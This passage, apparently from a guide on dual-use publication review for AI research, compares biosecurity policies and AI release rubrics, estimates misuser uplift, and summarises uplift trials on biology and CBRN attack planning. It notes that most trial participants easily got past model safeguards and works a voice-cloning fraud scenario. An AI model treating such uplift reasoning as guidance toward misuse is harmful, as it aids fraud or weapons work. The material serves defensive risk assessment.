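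The US government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. In 2007 the board proposed a definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC): research that, on current understanding, one can reasonably expect to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, plants, animals, the environment or materiel. A reviewer applying this definition has to judge what the research can reasonably be expected to yield, whether someone could misapply it directly, and whether the misuse would threaten something on the list. The first test excludes remote speculation, and the second excludes results that would need years of further work. The second test decides most cases, and it suits AI papers well because a reviewer can answer it by listing what a misuser would still need.

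The board also wrote questions for deciding how to communicate a result, which are the part of the biosecurity literature closest to an AI reviewer's task. The reviewer asks whether the paper contains new information that someone could misuse, whether it exposes a weakness in public health preparedness, how soon and how badly someone could exploit it, and what benefits publishing would bring. The reviewer uses the answers to recommend content, timing and distribution, the same three choices that Whittlestone and Ovadya later described for AI. Options for content include leaving the paper as it is, adding context and removing detail.

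The board's advice has no legal force. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), a review of how several fields handle dangerous knowledge, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues note that some scientists have said they would have published even if the board had advised against it. In its best-known intervention, the board recommended removing details of experiments with H5N1 bird flu, then reversed that recommendation.

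### What US policy now requires

For most of the time since, the government has combined the definition with lists. Under a 2012 policy, officials first checked whether a project used one of 15 named agents and aimed at one of seven types of outcome, and only then whether it met the definition of DURC. A 2024 policy covered many more agents, raised the number of outcomes to nine and added a category for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, restricting federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and giving officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger properties.

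The replacement took more than fourteen months. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July. In its opening paragraph the government states that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research in any circumstance. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a project counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions:

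- it involves a biological agent and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the listed outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment;
- it could result in significant negative consequences for society.

Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both criteria. If a project might meet them, the institution analyzes its risks and benefits and plans how to reduce the risks, and an independent body reviews the case on behalf of the whole government. Institutions have to assess all their life-science projects, including those that raise no suspicion. An institution that breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years.

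Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, counts seven categories of outcome and finds that most were already in the Fink report. The new policy drops the requirement that the organism also be on a list.

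Wain-Hobson praised the provision for borderline cases, since no number of lists can cover everything biology will produce. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would make it less clear what the government will fund. Other experts objected to the restrictions themselves, telling Infection Control Today in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. According to that article, the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, about when agencies' 120 days for writing guidance ran out.

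An AI group will usually fall outside these rules even if it works on biology. Wain-Hobson explains that the policy applies to computational research if it results in a biological agent that would meet the definition. Purely computational work stays permitted unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has designated as of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) adds that the White House will convene a group to monitor developments that combine biology and AI. A paper on a model that designs proteins could therefore be hazardous and still need no federal review, so an AI reviewer should not treat the absence of a legal duty as a sign of safety.

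### The WHO framework and the Dutch quickscan

The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) is much broader than the American rules. It covers laboratory accidents, the security of dangerous materials and dual-use research, and offers values, governance tools and checklists to governments, research institutions, funders and publishers. Each country decides which research needs oversight. A reviewer judging a single paper will find little in it to apply, but an organisation could use it to decide who should be responsible at each stage of a project.

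The Netherlands Biosecurity Office built the Dutch dual-use quickscan as a web page for scientists who work with microorganisms and who had told the office, in effect, that they couldn't work out what to do from existing guidance. The scientist answers fifteen yes/no questions about the characteristics of the organism, the knowledge and technology involved, and the consequences of misuse. The answers indicate how much dual-use potential the work has, and the scientist takes this result to a biorisk adviser. The office recommends repeating the scan as the project develops.

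The format's simplicity makes it attractive to AI groups, most of which have no security specialist, but also limits it. A yes counts the same whether the effect is slight or enormous, and the person answering wants to publish, so Partnership on AI's warning about admitted risks applies here too.

### The questionnaire of Wasil and colleagues

Wasil and colleagues, inspired by checklists in aviation, health care and AI research, wrote ten questions for an AI company to answer before a major release of a paper or model. The first covers harmful uses and ways to mitigate them. The reviewer then imagines that the release has already caused great harm and explains how that might have happened. If any of these explanations is at least somewhat plausible, the company should consider releasing the work another way.

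That bar for action is deliberately low because the action is only to consider alternatives. The suggested definition of a catastrophe is an incident with 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in economic losses. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is hundreds of billions of dollars, more than a hundred times higher. The voice-copying paper, with its additional £5 million of fraud a year, would still fall far short of the lower threshold. The reviewer would record the fraud under the opening question, which has no trigger.

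The next four questions cover competition among developers, public reaction and the effects on the rest of the industry. One reverses the situation: if a rival had released this work and the company did not have it, would the company change its thinking, find it easier to build highly capable AI, or feel pressure to hurry? This is useful because people judge their reaction to a rival's paper more honestly than they judge the importance of their own. The question helps assess how useful the work would be to capable laboratories, but not so much how useful it would be to fraudsters. Another question asks what would happen if every group released work of this kind, which is Shevlane and Dafoe's rule put as a question. The remaining questions cover the benefits of release, whether a more limited release could achieve them, and whether anyone outside has challenged the plan. The form ends with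 a proposal that states what to release, to whom, when, how and why, and how the company will prevent leaks and monitor the effects.

The completed form goes to the company's leaders and possibly to a review board with at least one member each from the technical safety, governance and security teams. To save time, the board would exempt most papers after reading the abstract and skimming the rest. Wasil and colleagues expected three to ten decisions to need full review at each company, and pointed out that OpenAI had listed only 18 publications for 2022. They worried that board members might fear retaliation if they opposed a paper their leaders were keen to publish. They left each company to decide whether the board's decisions would be binding.

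They cite reviews of health care checklists, which found better detection of safety risks and fewer fatal complications, as evidence that forms of this kind work. This evidence applies only partly to research papers, because a reviewer has to make an estimate, while a surgical checklist mostly records whether someone has taken a step. The authors also warn that researchers may treat the form as a formality or use it to justify a decision they have already made.

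Their third proposal addresses how long it will take others to find the result, which the questionnaire neglects. Under "responsive release", a group writes up a sensitive finding, dates it, and stores it in an encrypted private repository. It publishes when another team publishes something sufficiently similar, or after a set period if it chooses. In terms of the earlier formula, the group waits until the years of advance availability are about zero, so that publishing adds little harm or benefit. The dated record preserves some of the group's credit, though the two teams would probably share the citations. Over the years, a repository would also show how long such findings take to appear elsewhere, on which reviewers currently have very little evidence.

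### Two rubrics for the speed of AI progress

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a sheet for authors whose work is meant to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Seven of its fifteen questions need written answers, and the other eight have boxes to tick. The first eight questions cover how the work might reduce the risk and whether it is likely to matter. For instance, authors tick a box if their method trades off strongly against economic usefulness, because developers under competitive pressure would then be unlikely to adopt it without firm regulation.

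The six questions that bear on publication come next. Authors explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, then describe a way in which it hastens general capabilities or the onset of existential risk. They tick boxes if the work advances tasks that ordinary capabilities research already pursues, if it helps with general goals such as efficiency, planning or helpfulness, if the ability it concerns correlates with general intelligence in people, or if it improves safety only through other capabilities. These questions turn Anthropic's criterion into a worksheet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, whose status safety researchers disputed, would get ticks for helpfulness and for following clear instructions.

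No answer on Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet triggers any action. They state that individual responses do not settle whether a project helps, and that a tick for general tasks is some evidence against the work but not decisive. They also filled in sheets for five papers, all of which they regard as reducing risk, so a reviewer has no example of a sheet that should have stopped a paper and cannot tell how many ticks would be too many.

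Conjecture, an AI safety company, went further and attached consequences to its rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the arrival of very capable AI, a much narrower definition of information hazard than Bostrom's. The company presumes that five kinds of disclosure are hazardous. The first three are sharing code that trains networks faster, a technique that does so, or a specific theory that leads to such a technique. The other two are letting outsiders learn that Conjecture uses, or is interested in using, a published technique for faster training. These last two are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense, because they draw attention to a technique that is already public.

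Conjecture labels every project secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, only stated groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. A new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret, and the company's information-hazard coordinator, then its chief executive, must justify any refusal to make a project secret. Making a private project public requires the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. These rules make secrecy easier to impose than to lift, which is reasonable if one accepts Conjecture's premise that a leak could be catastrophic and is irreversible.

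Under this rule, a harmless paper can draw a mistaken objection. As an invented example, if a project has ten members who decide independently, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paper, at least one will object 40 per cent of the time. The policy covers who decides and how, but has little guidance on judging hard cases. Conjecture said in 2022 that it would write better guidelines for assigning labels after some months of trial. Its policy would not apply to the voice-copying paper unless that paper contained a faster way to train networks.

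Conjecture supports its strictness with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is 74 per cent, and at 95 per cent each it falls to 21 per cent. Wasil and colleagues make a similar calculation for 100 people at 99.5 per cent each. They give the chance of a leak as 60 per cent, but that is the chance that the secret survives, and the chance of a leak is 39 per cent. A group that decides to withhold a paper has to consider how many colleagues already know the result.

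### The rubrics against the five factors

"In part" means a rubric addresses the factor but doesn't require an estimate of it. The WHO framework has no row because it is a guide to building institutions.

| Rubric | Help to misusers | Time until others find it | Severity | Countermeasures | Benefit to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Yes, as marginal capability | In part, through computation | In part, through the six factors | Yes | In part, in a footnote |
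| Fink report's list | Left out | Left out | Implied | In part | Left out |
| NSABB questions on communication | Yes | Left out | Yes | In part | Yes |
| U.S. government policy of 2026 | Left out | Left out | Yes | Yes | In part, for borderline projects |
| Dutch quickscan | In part | Left out | Yes | In part | Left out |
| Wasil and colleagues, questionnaire | In part | Left out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
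| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Left out | Left out | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Conjecture | Left out | Left out | Assumed | Left out | Left out |

Almost none of the rubrics include the time factor. That is understandable in the biosecurity lists, which officials apply before an experiment to decide whether anyone should do the work at all. It is a serious gap for a finished AI paper, since several groups may be close to the same result. The rubrics also cover help to misusers unevenly. Wasil and colleagues include harmful consequences but no question about the baseline, so a reviewer could describe an alarming misuse without noticing that existing tools already allow it.

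### Could topic lists work for AI?

With a list, a reviewer can check an abstract in a minute, authors know in advance what will attract attention, and nobody has to accuse a colleague of anything. But choosing what to list is difficult. The US government's lists of organisms were precise but did not cover research on unlisted organisms, and the government has now dropped them. Critics have complained that the broader test that replaced them is vague.

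AI has no good equivalent of a biosecurity list of organisms because its methods are too general. Partnership on AI gives the example of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network during training. A new version of it is so far from any application that it could have countless consequences. The general goals that Hendrycks and Mazeika list have the same problem, since a reviewer who treated a tick there as a reason for review would have to review most machine learning research.

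A list of outcomes on the Fink model looks more workable. For AI, it might include results that defeat a widely used safeguard or detector, expose a flaw in a system people already rely on, make a known abuse many times cheaper, or let untrained people carry out an attack that used to need experts. The voice-copying paper would match the item on cost, and the hypothetical paper that made copying ten times cheaper would match it even more clearly, although its contribution was incremental.

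Even a good list could only start a review. Say an organisation produces 1,000 papers a year, 10 of them hazardous, and its list flags 8 of those along with a tenth of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then examine 107 papers to find 8 hazardous ones, about one in thirteen, so refusing every flagged paper would be far too strict. The list would also miss two hazardous papers, so the organisation would need another route to review, such as letting any colleague refer a paper.

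The organisation would also have to decide how much of its list to publish. Publishing outcomes this general reveals little, since criminals already know that they want cheaper attacks. A list of specific methods that worried the reviewers would be an attention hazard and should stay internal. Both versions need regular revision, because a category that covers only a few papers at first can cover half the field a few years later, as Partnership on AI's entry on human capabilities now does.

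## Estimating how much the paper adds to what misusers can already do

Marginal uplift is the first thing to estimate, because the other factors hardly matter if it is close to zero. To estimate it, the reviewer writes a threat model, establishes what misusers can do without the paper, identifies what holds them back, and checks whether the paper removes that obstacle.

### From the threat model to the missing step

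A threat model should cover the misuser's aims, money, skill and equipment, as well as the misuser, the method and the victim. These details change what counts as uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. For a lone amateur who wants to cause a public disturbance, uplift could mean completing a procedure with poor materials and no new equipment. For someone who wants to poison particular people, it would mean producing enough of a toxin, so a test would measure the yield of a harmless substitute. Most papers need more than one threat model. The voice-copying paper needs at least one for a lone fraudster and one for an organised gang.

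The baseline for that misuser includes the published literature, search engines, services for sale and AI models. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, clearly belong in it. The evidence supports also including the help that closed models, which a company runs on its own servers, are supposed to refuse. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6 per cent of the participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. That figure comes from models of mid-2025, and some participants had experience testing models, so other people may find it harder.

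The reviewer then lists the steps between having the result and causing harm, and asks where this misuser would fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraudster wants to steal from a pensioner by phoning her in her grandson's voice. He gets a usable recording of the grandson 90 per cent of the time, copies the voice convincingly 20 per cent of the time, and gets the money out before the bank stops him 30 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, 5.4 per cent of his attempts succeed. A paper that raises the copying step to 80 per cent quadruples his overall success rate to 21.6 per cent, while one that makes the recording step certain raises it only to 6 per cent.

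Improving one step can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1 divided by that step's current chance. The limit is 5 for copying the voice and about 1.1 for getting the recording, so the weakest steps leave the most room for uplift. The other steps still limit the overall chance. Even with perfect copying, this fraudster would succeed only 27 per cent of the time, because the bank would stop most of his transfers.

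Finally, the reviewer asks whether the paper removes the weak step for this misuser. Shevlane and Dafoe break this into smaller questions about whether the misuser would read and understand the paper, how much else he would need, and whether he could turn a defensive result into an attack, for example by studying a detector's design to evade it. The answers depend heavily on the field. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that in biology the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge, and a paper mostly conveys knowledge. In software, a paper that comes with working code can supply the whole missing step.

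### The six-step marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a fuller version of this procedure. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security and wrote it for open foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models with freely available weights. For each kind of misuse, the analyst takes six steps:

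1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that would be, with what resources.
2. **Existing risk.** Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe the technical and legal protections already in place.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open models add, given the existing risk and defences.
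5. **Ease of defending.** Estimate how readily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the analysis takes for granted, such as how fast the technology will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. The first was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, including programs that feed software random inputs until it breaks. Defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for the purpose, so the marginal risk was low. The second was fake sexual images of people made without their consent. People could already make these with Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and one automated service had produced more than 100,000 of them. But users could tune open models to depict a specific person,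 and anyone could then run the tuned model without expertise. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak.

Both harms existed before open models, so that fact alone did not settle either case. Open models let people make fake images without the skill this used to require, but for software attackers they duplicated tools already in use.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against the framework and found six of them incomplete. They stress that an incomplete analysis may still be right, but it cannot by itself show that open models add risk. They think the gaps help explain why the debate was so contentious, because people were analysing different steps under different assumptions.

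To use the framework on a paper, a reviewer replaces "open models" with "this paper". In the fourth step, the reviewer needs to state what they are comparing the paper with. Kapoor and colleagues allow several comparisons, such as web search or a closed model, and a reviewer can compare the full release with releasing no paper or only the text. As with open models, the framework does not weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only misuses that somebody has thought of.

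### Who gains most from publication

Publication does not help people who could not use the result, and it gives little help to people who would have had it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe say that those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A group's gain from publication is the chance that it could use the result once the paper is out, minus the chance that it could do the same thing without the paper.

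Which misusers gain from a paper depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extremes. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the result, so independent discovery can be ignored and even very capable misusers gain. In the "script kiddie" case, named after computer-security slang for people who run attack programs they could not write, the result takes almost no skill to apply, so even the least capable misusers gain.

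The table uses invented figures to apply this to three versions of the voice-copying paper. Each percentage is the share of a group that could copy voices well enough for fraud.

| Group | Number | Yearly theft by each one able to copy voices | Able now | With the text | With text and code | With text, code and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone fraudsters | 2,000 | £20,000 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 14% |
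| Gangs with a programmer | 40 | £300,000 | 50% | 55% | 70% | 75% |
| Well-funded groups with researchers | 4 | £1 million | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Added theft per year | | | | £1.0 million | £3.2 million | £5.0 million |

The text conveys the idea and helps the well-funded groups most, raising their share by ten percentage points. The code helps the gangs most. Adding the weights to the code raises the share of lone fraudsters by only three more points, but there are so many of them that this adds 60 people. The total for the full release is the £5 million a year assumed earlier for this paper. Leaving out the weights reduces it to £3.2 million, and the detection tool would have to reduce it the rest of the way to £2.5 million.

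Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a paper by the most capable misusers alone. Researchers often argue that a hostile state could do the work itself. That may be true, but a reviewer who counted only the well-funded groups here would put the added theft at £0.4 million for every version and conclude that releasing the code and weights adds no harm.

### What uplift trials have found

For AI models, researchers have begun to measure uplift directly in trials. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift ratio is the score of people with the model divided by the score of people without it, so 1 means no uplift and 5 means people with the model score five times as high. If people without the model score zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro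 and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that calls for the closest scrutiny.

However, zero successes in a small trial is weak evidence of a new capability. If none of 76 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 4 per cent. The ratio is also the same whether success rises from one in a million attempts to five in a million or from one in ten to five in ten, so a reviewer needs the two rates as well.

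*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on five tasks that model the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Both groups had the internet, including preprint servers where researchers post papers, and one group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants got safety training but no instruction in technique.

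On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small (P = 0.759). Some other results favoured the models. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the group without models, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The researchers also tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and at 21 of them more of the model group had got past the step. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling.

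The records partly show why the models did not help more. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do the manual work.

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had three days to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with the model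 and three without it had finished. The individual results show that one finisher in each group had a product that failed the final test, which reduces the totals to three and two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the pilot cannot show how a misuser working alone would have done.

The gains were much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a headline odds ratio of 4.16. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase.

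Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tackled a different problem, which is deciding how much uplift is enough to matter. The group, mostly from Amazon, recruited 527 people with a little relevant education to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped with. Some participants wrote a plan with the model from the start. Others wrote one with a search engine and then revised it with the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if, on at least one measure of the plans' quality, two things held:

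- the improvement was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons;
- it amounted to at least a tenth of the measure's scale.

Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this test. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

The experts also rated how well the model instructed the participants. They judged 19 to 69 per cent of its instruction, depending on the domain, to be as good as an expert teacher's, yet three of the four domains showed no material uplift. Expert-quality content in a paper is therefore not by itself evidence that misusers could do more with it.

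Gupta and colleagues' rule is strict and errs towards missing real effects. It requires the model to help both with writing a plan from scratch and with improving an existing one, but a misuser can gain from the second alone. Vaccaro and colleagues would rather risk false alarms, because overlooking a dangerous effect is worse. They recommend lenient corrections and reporting the uncorrected results as well.

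### What carries over to a paper

No published trial appears to have measured how much a paper adds to what misusers can do. In the trials above, both groups could read the published literature, and the researchers varied access to the model. A reviewer needs a trial in which both groups have access to models and only one has the new paper.

The closest test of what a paper adds is a single task in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in which every participant received the paper describing the method they needed. It was the only one of eight sets of tasks where models did not help, with an average score of 0.534 for people with models and 0.582 for people without. The researchers suspect that having the paper let participants read about the method instead of searching for it. If so, having the right paper can reduce the need for a model. But the result doesn't show how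 much the paper itself added, because no group worked without it. Only about fifteen people took part, and the researchers acknowledge that they left out a required part of the instructions.

The laboratory trials suggest that information alone only partly prepares a novice for hands-on work. This applies to a paper at least as much as to a model, since a paper cannot answer questions. It applies less to new results. Hong and colleagues tested a known procedure, so their trial cannot show how much a new idea would help someone who already has the skills. Most AI papers are also about software, for which the computer-based results are a better guide than the laboratory ones.

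The trials also give reviewers reason to distrust their intuition about success rates. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks. A separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Both sets of forecasts were too high for both groups and included a large difference between them that did not appear. The planners also underestimated how many people would grow cells without help. A reviewer's guess about one paper is unlikely to be more accurate, so it should be given as a range.

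A research group can run a small test using the revision design from Gupta and colleagues. A colleague with roughly the misuser's skills spends a day on a harmless version of the task, using search and current models, then tries again with the paper. One or two people are too few to estimate a rate, but the test shows where they got stuck and whether the paper got them past it. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such observations are more useful than significance tests, because people and settings vary too much for a single verdict. A reviewer still needs a number for the harm formula, and the observations help to justify it.

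### Four ways the estimate goes wrong

**The baseline goes out of date quickly.** Vaccaro and colleagues note that models advance from week to week, while a large human study takes months. Hong and colleagues say that newer models specialised for biology make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, a task at which their participants' models often failed. Kapoor and colleagues' analysis of software flaws dates from February 2024, and OpenAI's later rating of Astra's cybersecurity abilities is reason to redo it before relying on its verdict.

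Better models can raise or lower the estimate. If a current model can already explain the result, the paper adds less than it would have a year ago. If models now help weaker readers understand and apply papers, including papers with details left out, it adds more. A reviewer should therefore date the estimate of what misusers can already do and check it again just before release. The reviewer can test this directly by asking current models for the result without showing them the paper. The questions should be limited to what a misuser would think to ask, because a reviewer who knows the answer can easily lead the model to it. For a sensitive result, a model that runs on the group's own computers is safer, because questions sent to an outside company could reveal the result.

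Hong and colleagues, Romero-Severson and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues all studied people with little training, which fits the fear that AI will make weapons accessible to amateurs. Research papers, however, are written for specialists, and the readers who gain most may be trained people who lack one piece of what they need. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can make better use of a model's suggestions because they recognise the wrong ones. The same is probably true of a paper. A reviewer who asks only whether a beginner could use the result will often find little uplift and overlook how the paper could help gangs that include a programmer.

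A trial that finds no significant difference may still have missed a real effect. The trial by Hong and colleagues found none on its main measure, but so few people finished that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. To support a claim that a model is safe, Vaccaro and colleagues want an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. They give a fivefold increase as an example of such an effect, and want a trial to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

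By that standard the pooled estimate is fairly reassuring, since its interval stops at 2.62. If a doubling would already be serious, the same data cannot exclude it. The size of a trial also depends on which rise it needs to detect. By a standard approximation, detecting a rise from 5 to 25 per cent with that reliability takes about 75 people in each group, while detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent takes about 700. A single paper is likely to add less than a whole AI model does, so a trial of a paper would usually need the larger group size. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

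Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging the family of methods that a paper is likely to lead to, rather than the paper only as it stands. They recall an objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation, but later models soon began to let users specify details such as a headline. Taken literally, the recommendation would hold one paper responsible for everything built on it. A workable compromise is to estimate the paper's own uplift, then write down which missing piece would make it much larger and whether anyone is working on that piece.

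### "It is all public already"

Authors often say that everything in their paper is already public, and sometimes they are right. Kapoor and colleagues count a model that only repeats what is on Wikipedia as duplicating an existing risk. But often the information is public only in the sense that someone could in principle find it. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), which discusses the ethics of research on a large preprint server, distinguishes information buried among millions of files from information that research has made easier to find. Apart from the attention hazard, researchers can add to the danger by making scattered material searchable and by checking which parts are genuine. A review article on methods of fraud could do both without containing any new facts.

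The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some idea of how much public information helps. The procedure was in the open literature, but 71 of the 76 people with internet access still failed to complete the core tasks. The models make information much easier to find, yet they did not raise the completion rate. For hands-on work, those who say that everything is public can fairly cite this result in reply, and it supports the view that skill was the barrier. It does not help their case for software, where finding a method that works may be most of the job.

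A related claim is that misusers can already buy what the paper describes. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* relies partly on this argument, and a market is better evidence of what misusers can already do than the mere possibility of finding something. A reviewer should still ask what the service costs and who can buy it. If a voice-copying service charges £500 a month and checks its customers, a free program with trained weights gives something new to fraudsters who cannot pay or would not pass the checks. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* also argues that withholding its measurements would leave platforms and policymakers unable to judge how serious the problem is. That argument concerns the benefit to defenders and would hold even if the paper helped misusers a great deal, so it belongs in a different part of the estimate.

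A claim that misusers can already find a paper's sensitive content is easy to test. The authors list where a misuser could find each sensitive part today. Then someone who has seen neither the paper nor the list gets a day to find the same things, using only the threat model. Whatever that person finds belongs in the baseline, and whatever only the authors could locate counts towards the paper's uplift.

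## Estimating how soon others would find the result

A misuser who cannot get a result today may get it next year, when another group publishes it. That wait is the time factor in the formula. Authors tend to say only that "someone else will publish it soon", which could mean six weeks or three years.

### Turning "soon" into months

The simplest assumption is that each month, if nobody else has published the result yet, there is the same chance p that someone will. Let m be the mean wait in months. After one month, the probability that nobody has published is 1 − p, and the expected remaining wait in that case is m again. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. A monthly chance of 12.5 per cent gives a mean wait of 8 months, and 50 per cent gives 2 months.

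Most people find it easier to guess the chance that others will find the result within a year than within a month. If the yearly chance is A, the monthly chance is p = 1 − (1 − A)^(1/12). The table converts some guesses and applies them to the voice-copying paper, which has a net added harm of £3 million a year.

| Chance that someone else publishes within a year | Monthly chance | Mean wait | Net added harm |
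|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8% | 54 months | £13.6 million |
| 50% | 5.6% | 18 months | £4.5 million |
| 80% | 12.5% | 8 months | £2.0 million |
| 95% | 22% | 4.5 months | £1.1 million |

Suppose a reviewer gives a rival an even chance of publishing within a year, and assumes the chance is the same in each month until then and afterwards. The mean wait is then nearly eighteen months rather than twelve, because in half the cases the wait is longer than a year, and sometimes much longer. The wait can also run well past the mean. If the mean is eight months, there is still a one in five chance that nobody has published after a year.

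The expected wait is shorter when several groups are working towards the same result. If four groups each have a 3.3 per cent chance of publishing in a given month and work independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes that month is about 12.6 per cent. If all four are waiting for the same dataset, the combined chance is closer to 3.3 per cent than to 12.6.

Reviewers are usually unsure of p, the monthly chance that someone else publishes the result, and averaging its possible values can make the expected wait look too short. Suppose p is equally likely to be 50 per cent, because a rival is about to finish, or 5 per cent, because nobody is working on it. The mean waits are 2 and 20 months, so the expected wait is 11 months. Averaging the two chances first gives 27.5 per cent and a wait of only 3.6 months. If three months then pass and nobody publishes, the 5 per cent case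 becomes much more likely and the expected remaining wait rises to about 18 months. If reviewers have been expecting someone to publish any day for half a year, they need a new estimate.

### Clues to the monthly chance

An estimate can start with the number of rival groups that have the skills, data and motivation to work on the problem. The cost of computation limits that number. Thousands of groups could afford a $50,000 experiment, but very few could afford a $50 million one.

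Concurrent preprints are more direct evidence because they show what rivals are working on. If three preprints in two months each solve part of the problem, others will probably find the full result in a few months. An absence of preprints is weaker evidence that the result is far off, because preprints report work done months earlier, and a company with an embargo like the one reported at Google DeepMind could be half a year ahead of what it has published.

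The estimate also depends on how surprising the idea is. Many people will think of combining two popular methods, but an idea that contradicts what most of the field believes may go unfound for years. Authors judge surprise badly because a solution looks obvious once they have it. A better test is to describe the problem, without the solution, to five able colleagues outside the project and ask how they would attack it. If two of them propose the paper's method, other groups have probably thought of it too.

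An organisation can check such guesses against its own history. For each past paper, it counts the months between the first internal result and publication, and notes whether another group published the same result in that time. Suppose that 20 papers took a total of 120 months to publish, and that another group published first in 6 cases. Then p is 6/120, or 5 per cent a month, and the mean time until another group publishes is 20 months. The count leaves out the months after publication, since rivals who have read a paper stop looking for its result.

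### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known test in AI of how soon others can reproduce a withheld result began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. In August, after OpenAI had released a version about half that size, two master's students at Brown University published their own replication of the largest one. OpenAI released the original in November.

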